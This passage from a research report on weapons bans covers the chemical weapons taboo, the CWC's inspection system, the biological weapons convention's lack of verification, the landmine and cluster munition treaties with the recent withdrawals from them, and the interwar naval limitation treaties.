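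The Pacific war is the best evidence that something besides fear of retaliation kept states from using gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that the United States had no retaliation to fear. They are probably right about the first point but a little too confident about the second, since Japan had gas and was using it in China. They also list later wars in which the stronger side did not use gas even though it risked no retaliation in kind, including Korea, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Vietnam and Afghanistan are doubtful examples, because American forces used tear gas extensively in Vietnam and the United States accused the Soviet Union of using toxic agents in Afghanistan.

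Low military value only partly explains why armies refrained from using gas. Masks and protective clothing work better against gas than most defences do against other new weapons, so two well-equipped armies could expect to gain little from it. But gas plainly worked against unprotected troops, and Price and Tannenwald point out that military establishments often rated it favourably. Its value therefore depended on whether the enemy had masks. Armies without masks mostly had no gas to retaliate with either, so this explanation is hard to separate from fear of retaliation.

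Historians of the Second World War also stress that armies were not ready to fight with gas. Price and Tannenwald accept this but attribute it to legal and moral opposition between the wars, which they argue had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. As a result, few commanders had plans or trained units for it when war came. Officers also disliked gas for practical reasons, such as its dependence on the wind, and nobody has shown how much of their neglect came from each cause.

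The political scientist Richard Price has done most to develop the argument that a norm restrained governments. His evidence is how people defended the use of gas. In 1915 Germany called gas no worse than other weapons. In the 1920s the American senator David Reed went further and said that blinding an enemy for an hour was kinder than bayoneting him. By the 1980s nobody argued this way. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then claimed a right of self-defence while saying it supported the general ban. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the radio history programme BackStory, Price adds that the longer gas went unused, the more firmly people believed that nobody should use it.

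Price emphasises the role of chance in the origin of the norm against chemical weapons, including an unimportant declaration and an advertising campaign that backfired. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, traces it to the older association of poison with treachery and invisible killing. If Moon is right, campaigners against gas could draw on centuries of disgust, an advantage that campaigners against most new weapons lack.

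The norm also protected some people more than others. The 1899 declaration covered only the states that had joined it, and Italy excused its attacks by claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they lived "on a civilized continent" and so saw the matter differently.

Denials are ambiguous evidence, because a government may hide its use of gas out of shame or to avoid sanctions. Fear of retaliation seems to best explain which armies came under gas attack, but the norm against gas better explains why it never became an ordinary weapon, even for states that could have used it without facing retaliation.

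### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. SIPRI (2026) counts 193 members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted use and keeps a type and quantity that fit that use. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but filling a bomb with it is illegal. Police may use tear gas on rioters, although the convention bans it as a method of warfare. The definition also covers toxic chemicals invented after the convention opened for signature in 1993.

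A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the parts of its civilian industry that the convention covers. It updates the industrial declarations every year. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how much it must report.

| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Examples | Main limit or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
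| 1 | Weapons and close ingredients with almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine and protection |
| 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and inks | Plants report above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, chloropicrin | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year |

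**Routine inspection.** Inspectors visit a selection of the declared plants, compare the equipment, stocks and records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples. The OPCW's 2027 budget pays for 241 industrial inspections, while several thousand plants are open to inspection. Because the schedules define what inspectors look for, a company can answer their questions without revealing everything else it makes.

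A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory. The 41 elected members of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the accused state cannot refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice. The state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site. It may cover equipment and lock computers there to protect its secrets, provided that it tries to answer the accusation in some other way.

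These provisions address Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. It is uncertain whether they work, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. A member that requests one has to reveal some of its intelligence and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention check declared weapons against the inventory, seal the stores, and watch at the destruction plants as workers burn or neutralise the agents. Members declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia held almost 40,000 and the United States nearly 28,000. Both countries missed the original 2007 deadline and an extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, completing the destruction of all stocks declared by then.

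The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated more of a weapon under international supervision than any other ban adopted after a weapon had spread. However, it was not responsible for all of this destruction. In 1985, eight years before the treaty, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the ageing American stock, while allowing it to build newer weapons. The treaty permanently ended that replacement programme and gave Russia a reason to destroy its own stock at the same time.

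### Stocks that nobody declared

Inspectors can more easily confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared than find the ones it has hidden. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other states shipped most of them abroad for destruction. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack had reinforced the norm against chemical weapons, because both sides denied responsibility and Syria had agreed to disarm.

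His judgement of the diplomacy has held up better than any hope that it would end the attacks. According to SIPRI, observers believed that Syria's programme was gone by 2016, until OPCW investigations proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. UN and OPCW investigators attributed sarin and chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. In 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before (Newsday, 2026).

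The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 brought the cooperation that the penalty had failed to secure from his government. In its decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW's Executive Council welcomed the chance to work with the new government after "more than 11 years of obstruction". Inspectors announced in May 2026 that they had found dozens of hidden munitions. The council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July and, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026), approved a detailed plan the same day to verify the destruction of weapons at Al-Qutayfah. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 munitions. They had collected evidence of cheating for years but could not force a hostile government to hand over its weapons.

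Russia poses a different problem for the inspectorate. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero in November 2026, again holds Russian operatives responsible for the attack, which also led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. It adds that a Novichok-type agent poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020 and that the toxin epibatidine very probably killed him in 2024. Russia denies involvement. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, but a system that checks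 tonnes at factories has little chance of finding the tiny quantity an assassin needs.

#### Tear gas in Ukraine

The largest current dispute concerns CS, a tear gas that most police forces own. On 20 September 2024 a drone dropped a gas grenade into a Ukrainian trench near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* reported that two laboratories working for the OPCW found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. That headline goes further than the finding. The OPCW identified the chemical but did not name Russia, as the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* points out.

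Ukraine named Russia in a national investigation, whose results it sent to all OPCW members in November 2026. According to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, investigators traced the grenade from a Russian state factory through an army depot to the front. The OPCW's staff confirmed that the investigators' procedures met its standards. stol.it's *Russland setzte Tränengas gegen ukrainische Truppen ein* calls this the first inquiry to link such weapons to the Russian military.

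Ukraine also claims more than 14,000 attacks with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing treatment. This count is much weaker evidence than the laboratory results because one of the warring sides compiled it, and a Ukrainian officer told The Kyiv Independent that his forces could identify the gas in only 15 of the 323 cases they recorded in October 2024. Russia rejects the accusations, and TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* quotes Russia's ambassador accusing Ukraine of using chloropicrin and riot-control chemicals.

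On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible (The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). OPCW members had by then denied Russia a seat on the Executive Council for the fourth consecutive time. Russia received 46 votes, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*).

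Tear gas rarely kills by itself. According to Western intelligence findings reported by Reuters, Russian forces have used it to drive soldiers out of trenches and shoot them in the open. Small drones make this easier because they can drop a gas grenade into a dugout. Crootof expected existing bans to weaken where new technology made the banned weapon more useful, and this seems to be such a case.

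### A convention without inspectors

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, mainly because officials saw little military use for them. It therefore gave up little by joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and had less reason to insist on inspections. Members promised not to develop, make or keep biological weapons. A member that suspects cheating can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

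The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, officially a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not inspect the plant.

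Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued while the Biological Weapons Convention was in force. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visits to one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the Russian military sites.

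Wasil and colleagues take the Soviet case as evidence that robust verification is essential. The case shows that the convention had no way of detecting a very large violation, but not that inspectors would have stopped one, since Moscow also kept its Novichoks out of the chemical declarations. Iraq offers better evidence of what inspection can do in biology. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals needed. Iraq then admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but it disclosed the weapons programme only after a senior official defected that August. The Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, with powers that no state would accept voluntarily.

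#### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded members to negotiate a verification protocol in the 1990s. The draft combined declarations of important laboratories, visits to check them, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said the protocol would do little to expose cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that inspections would endanger defence work and commercial secrets.

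The objection about secrets closely matches the transparency–security trade-off, and the large American biotechnology industry had much to lose. But the new Bush administration was also turning away from several other international agreements, so politics may have mattered as much as concern about laboratories' secrets. Other governments had been willing to accept the draft or keep negotiating.

#### Talks in 2026

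Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created a new working group in 2022, after what the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini called a 21-year deadlock. Its task includes compliance and verification, but its conclusions require consensus, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). SIPRI reports that procedural disputes prevented the group from adopting a substantive report in 2025.

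The group came closer to a deal in August 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed on about 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or in informal talks. Agreement on each paragraph holds only if members adopt the whole report, so the deal is less secure than that percentage implies. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned language about legally binding measures. Bencini warned that the process could implode without a deal. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and a review conference in 2027 will consider any report.

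Even complete success would not produce inspectors soon, because under the emerging consensus that CBW Events describes, the review conference would set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, says some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. He suggests the Geneva Protocol. That treaty already bans biological warfare, so its members could take up the investigation of alleged attacks, but it would give them no authority over stockpiles.

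### What each ban achieved

The biological weapons treaty has a better record on use than the chemical weapons treaty, even though it has no inspectors. Nobody has confirmed a large biological attack by a state in war since Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. Syria repeatedly used chemical weapons while it belonged to the chemical treaty, which does have inspectors. This difference probably has more to do with the weapons than with the rules. Chlorine and tear gas are easy to obtain and, unlike a disease, work at once.

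Inspectors made a clear difference to chemical weapons stocks. They can account for 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent, and their work in Syria produced grounds for suspicion long before the government fell. Nobody can give a comparable figure for biological weapons. The United States asserts that Russia and North Korea still have offensive biological programmes, but no international body can routinely check this.

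Chemical and biological weapons both spread less than governments once feared. In the late 1980s American officials thought that about 20 states had chemical weapons or wanted them, and only a handful are now under serious suspicion. Controls on chemical exports were one reason for the drop. Guthrie says the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. He may be right, but they would also have stayed rare if most armies did not want them, and the American decision of 1969 suggests that most did not.

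The Geneva Protocol is over a century old, and no state has withdrawn from the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention, but states have not always complied. The Soviet Union violated the biological ban from its first years, and Syria violated the chemical ban almost as soon as it joined. Both governments stayed in the treaties throughout, so counting members or withdrawals would have missed the two most serious violations.

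## Case histories of landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers have no inspectors. They rely on members' own reports and on campaigners who look for violations. Governments first discussed all three weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). There they agreed on an early ban on blinding lasers and weak rules on mines, but adopted no specific rules on cluster munitions. Governments that wanted stronger rules then negotiated the mine and cluster munition treaties outside the CCW.

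### How one state can block the CCW

Almost all of the CCW's rules about weapons are in separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can decline the rest.

Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block the start of negotiations on a new protocol or, once the text is ready, its adoption. A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a government can avoid its rules by staying out. But critics could still hold the agreed standard against states that stay out, so a government with a large arsenal may prefer that no such standard exists.

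The consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, but none has joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons under the same rule.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed wholly or partly to blind people permanently. It forbids states to use these weapons or transfer them to anyone, but not to make or keep them. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

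Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* treats the protocol on blinding lasers as a major exception, because states have seldom banned a weapon before its use in war. The ban was probably easier to agree on because no army yet relied on blinding lasers. However, the US Army had already developed portable lasers that could damage eyes as well as sensors, and a Chinese state company was advertising one at arms fairs. The Pentagon cancelled its leading portable laser in the same month that the CCW adopted the ban.

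Nobody has confirmed the use of a banned laser in war since then, but low demand may explain this better than the fact that the ban came early. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him, and the protocol let armies keep the lasers they valued most. Two earlier bans also came before the weapon had spread. The 1899 declaration on gas shells failed in the First World War, and several great powers refused to renew the ban on bombing from balloons in 1907, when aircraft were starting to look useful. Early bans seem easier to agree on, but the evidence that they survive a rise in the weapon's value is poor, and the ban on blinding lasers has never been tested in this way.

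### From weak mine rules to the Ottawa treaty

The CCW's original protocol on mines, from 1980, banned directing mines at civilians and required armies to record the location of planned minefields. It applied to wars between states, but many mine victims lived in countries with civil wars, such as Cambodia and Angola. Project Ploughshares says the protocol had limited support and poor adherence.

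Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons strengthened its landmine protocol, Protocol II, in May 1996. The new version covered civil wars, required mines to be detectable, and required those laid outside marked and guarded fields to self-destruct. But it still allowed antipersonnel mines, and it gave states up to nine years to meet some of the technical standards.

By then the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which six organisations had founded in 1992, had persuaded many governments to support a complete ban. Canada invited these governments to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria supplied a draft, and governments settled the text in Oslo in September 1997. The United States asked for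 an exception for the Korean peninsula and a delay before the main duties applied. The others refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks.

In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them. It doesn't cover mines meant for vehicles or devices that a soldier sets off by remote command. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The clearance deadline can be extended.

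### From deadlock to the cluster treaty

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode and can kill people years later, as mines do. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006 increased the pressure for a ban, but in November of that year CCW members could not agree to negotiate one. Norway then organised separate talks. Forty-six governments committed in Oslo in February 2007 to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. The treaty was adopted in Dublin in May 2008 and signed in Oslo that December.

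The CCW talks continued, and in 2011 the United States, Russia and other large holders of cluster munitions supported a weaker protocol that would have banned only those made before 1980. About 50 governments opposed it, many because it would have made newer munitions look legitimate after the 2008 treaty had banned them. This time, supporters of a strict rule used the consensus requirement to block a weak one.

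### What the breakaway talks changed

Mines and cluster munitions had been in use for decades, so the talks on these weapons required more of possessor states than the laser protocol had. The organisers made four changes to the way the CCW works.

They fixed the goal in advance. A government that joined had already accepted that the talks would produce a ban, so it could argue only about definitions and exceptions. They also set a deadline of little more than a year in the first case and less than two years in the second, which made delay a poor tactic.

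The rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt a text if consensus failed. A government that wanted an exception therefore had to persuade others instead of holding out, as the United States found in 1997. Campaigners, including survivors and people who cleared mines, also had a place in the conference rooms. They could propose wording and tell journalists which delegations were trying to weaken the text.

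These changes happened together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Some concessions also remained. The cluster treaty lets members fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, which mattered to NATO governments. Its definition also leaves out some weapons that carry only a few self-destroying submunitions, each of which seeks a single target. With those concessions, Britain gave up weapons it had used in Iraq in 2003. The talks produced stronger treaties because the largest holders, which would have weakened them, stayed outside.

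### Stocks, production and transfers

Most figures on results come from the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor, which the campaigners publish every year. The campaigners want the bans to succeed, but they also report violations by treaty members. The table combines the 2026 findings in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). An April fact sheet from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) also lists 112 members, and 12 states that have signed but not ratified. The count of 162 mine treaty members comes from the Landmine Monitor.

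| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines, by 94 states | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions, by 42 states |
| Non-members that make them or keep the option | 15 | 18 |
| Latest confirmed use by a member | Ukraine | None since 2008 |
| Latest use by non-members | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
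| People recorded killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including victims of other abandoned explosives | 1,063 |

Destroying stocks is the clearest success. No member of the cluster munitions treaty has any declared stock left to destroy, and Peru was the last to finish, in December 2023. Greece and Ukraine still hold mines in violation of the mine treaty. Both records depend on what governments declare, although a state that planned to use mines on a large scale would find it hard to hide them for long.

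The decline in production has begun to reverse. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC's *Major Findings* listed 12 remaining producers in 2024, and the 2026 list has 15. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor found evidence of new cluster munition production in four countries in 2025 (*Major Findings*, 2025) and in nine in 2026, including the NATO members Poland and Romania. Better information may account for some of this increase.

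At least 15 countries once supplied cluster munitions to at least 60 others. Handicap International knows of no forbidden transfer by a treaty member since the treaty entered into force in 2010. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a plan to ship almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through private firms. At least one of the firms is Bulgarian, and Bulgaria is a member, so the shipment could become the first known exception. The open trade in antipersonnel mines had nearly disappeared by the late 1990s, but the United States sent some to Ukraine in November and December 2024. The transfer violated Ukraine's treaty obligations but not those of the United States.

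### Casualties before and after

In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. The Monitor recorded about 9,000 victims in 1999, the year the treaty entered into force, and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. Comparing the Red Cross estimate with the Monitor's counts of reported cases would exaggerate the treaty's effect. The fall between 1999 and 2013 is better evidence, since reporting probably improved over those years. Clearance is a plausible cause, because 32 members have now cleared all their known minefields. The end of several wars must also have helped.

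The 6,929 victims recorded in 2025 were the most since 2020, and 10 per cent more than in 2024. About half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents are laying mines. In Syria, casualties rose because civilians have been returning to contaminated land since the Assad government fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Casualties can therefore rise after the fighting ends, without anyone laying a new mine. This is also why 39 of the 54 countries and areas with victims in 2025 are members of the treaty.

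Yearly counts for cluster munitions began only after states had agreed the ban, so they cannot be compared with earlier years. The total depends heavily on one war: of the 1,063 victims in 2025, 927 were in Ukraine. The worldwide total for 2024 was 314, but Ukrinform's *Ukraine records world's highest number of cluster munition casualties over past year* notes that about 40 attacks in Ukraine that year had no casualty figures, so some of the apparent threefold rise may be due to better counting.

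### Do the treaties restrain states outside them?

Supporters of the bans argue that they create a stigma, so that even a government that never joined will suffer politically for using the weapon. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) cites as evidence that Israel and Cambodia, both outside the cluster treaty, protested when they believed others had used cluster munitions against them. Project Ploughshares goes further and suggests that negotiating a humanitarian rule can itself lead governments to see less military value in a weapon.

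A protest by the victim of an attack is weak evidence of restraint. The 2026 Monitor found signs that Israel was producing cluster munitions, and Israel had signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. The Monitor also noted reports that Israel had used cluster munitions in Lebanon, but could not verify them.

American policy on mines is more persuasive evidence because the United States gave something up. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and barely used them for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But the export ban came five years before the treaty, so the early campaign or a change in military needs must explain it. American restraint has also weakened. The transfers to Ukraine ended the long halt in exports, and the 2026 Landmine Monitor lists the United States as a possible user of mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year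 high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-members, voted for the annual United Nations resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time.

The war in Ukraine is the hardest test of the argument. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that the Monitor attributes the contamination there to the most extensive use of mines in decades. Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both mines and cluster munitions throughout the invasion. Ukraine has also used cluster munitions, which it never promised to give up. Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025.

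Most of the 35 states outside the mine treaty did not lay mines in the latest reporting period. This is consistent with a stigma, but most of them were not fighting a war in which mines would have been useful. Stigma may still make sales harder or discourage casual use. It has done little to restrain governments fighting major wars, whose restraint would save the most people.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

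Until 2025 no state had left either treaty. Within a year, five had left one or both.

| State | Treaty | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

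In a joint statement on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said they recommended leaving the mine treaty because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. The Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines* adds that they wanted to consider every measure that would strengthen deterrence and defence. Finland followed two weeks later. Lithuania had already given much the same reason for leaving the cluster munitions treaty.

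Both treaties let a member leave six months after giving notice, so critics could object to these exits but could not call them violations. Ichikawa (2025), the Japanese diplomat then presiding over the mine treaty's meetings, expressed "deep regret" in *Statement by the 22MSP President*. At least 22 members, the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general voiced deep concern, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025).

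The military case for leaving the treaty is less clear than the legal one. Russian minefields did much to slow Ukraine's offensive in 2023, and officials in neighbouring countries noticed. But those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, and were protected by trenches and artillery. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International makes a similar objection in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób*, saying that nobody presented data during Poland's withdrawal showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops. Ploszka campaigns against mines, but a government answering him would need to show what antipersonnel mines add to its lawful defences.

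#### Ukraine tries to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. If a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, the mine treaty keeps it bound until the war ends. Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but on 18 July it instead told the United Nations that it had suspended the treaty from the previous day because of the war with Russia.

The mine treaty has no clause on suspension, but general treaty law allows suspension in some circumstances, so its legality was open to dispute. The ICBL wanted members to resolve this. In a submission to the members' meeting in December 2025, it warned that merely saying the treaty did "not provide for" suspension would not settle the question. It recalled that the negotiators in 1997 had considered a temporary exception for wars against non-members and rejected it.

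Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that sent formal objections. The meeting's final report adopted the stronger position, that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Members also called on Ukraine to return to its obligations, but they had no way to enforce this, and many were supplying it with weapons. Ukraine has since made and used mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones. It also received 28 per cent of the world's funding for mine clearance and related work in 2025.

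#### Restraint under threat

The states that left the mine treaty had good reason to think they might one day want mines. Finland and Poland joined it only in 2012, 15 years after its adoption. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and Lithuania, which did, has now left it. Before 2022 these states' compliance with the mine ban looked like success, but complying was easy while they felt safe. The selection effect is unusually visible here because the same governments withdrew when the threat grew.

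Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties, so fear of Russia doesn't fully determine whether a state leaves. Norway's short, remote border makes staying easier, but it had also led the talks on cluster munitions and hosted the final negotiations on mines. A government that has built part of its reputation on a ban has more to lose by leaving it.

The rule on wartime withdrawal may also have encouraged Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland to leave early. It prevents a member from dropping the ban during a war, so it gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. These five countries could leave lawfully because nobody had attacked them, while Ukraine had a far more urgent need but could not leave because it was already at war.

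These states destroyed their old stocks and now have to buy or make new ones. Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028, about three years after it gave notice of withdrawal. Poland intends to begin sooner and to buy almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, more than a quarter of all the mines the treaty's members have destroyed since it began.

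## Case histories of arms that rivals kept but limited

Rivals have agreed to limit even the weapons they valued most and meant to keep, such as battleships between the world wars and nuclear missiles during the Cold War.

### Battleships by the ton

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleship programmes that they were reluctant to pay for. Scharre and Lamberth regard the desire to avoid a costly race as a primary motive for the Washington Naval Treaty, which the three countries signed with France and Italy in February 1922. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, separately, of aircraft carriers. The capital-ship figures in the table come from FCDO (1924), the British government's official text.

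| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The American, British and Japanese tonnage limits were in a ratio of 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the limits allowed the United States and Britain 15 ships each of the largest size, and Japan 9. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio as 15:15:10, which slightly overstates Japan's share.

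These ceilings applied to replacement ships. In the meantime, each navy kept the ships the treaty listed by name, scrapped others, and with a few exceptions laid down no new capital ships for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this pause to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

Japan had good reasons to accept a smaller share. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, and that without a treaty they could easily have outbuilt Japan. The United States and Britain also promised not to fortify new bases across much of the western Pacific, which made Japan harder to attack.

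#### Compliance without inspectors

An extra battleship would have been easy to notice. A battleship took about three years to build, on one of the few slipways large enough, in a port where foreign naval attachés could see it. In most of the five countries, parliament voted the money in public. Each navy also had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement and report the ship's planned dimensions and displacement, and the others could check what they saw against a list of permitted ships.

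Outsiders could count ships much more easily than they could judge their tonnage. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well over their 10,000-ton limit. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia went into a British dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and Britain found that she was over the limit. After the treaty ended, Japan built the battleship Yamato behind screens, and the Americans did not learn until after the war that she displaced more than 60,000 tons. National intelligence had worked well partly because governments had made little effort to hide their battleships.

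#### From battleships to cruisers and carriers

The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries guns larger than eight inches. Navies could build as many ships as they liked within those limits, so all five navies began to build cruisers of about 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns.

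Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this new race, because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London treaty of 1930 capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

Navies had used little of their carrier allowance, and according to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, each country could convert two capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and Kaga, which took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. The limit on capital ships, the dominant weapon of 1922, thus helped navies build the carriers that succeeded them.

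#### Why Japan left

Japanese planners thought their navy needed 70 per cent of American strength to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and many officers resented the 60 per cent ratio from the start. The 1930 treaty gave Japan equality in submarines but held it to about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Naval officers accused the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, of overriding them, and a nationalist shot him that November. Supporters of the limits lost more ground after the army seized Manchuria in 1931.

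In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty. It then demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States, and walked out of new talks in London in January 1936 when they refused. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships and guns but not the total number. The treaty would limit battleship guns to 14 inches only if the other Washington powers joined. Japan did not, so the limit rose to 16 inches.

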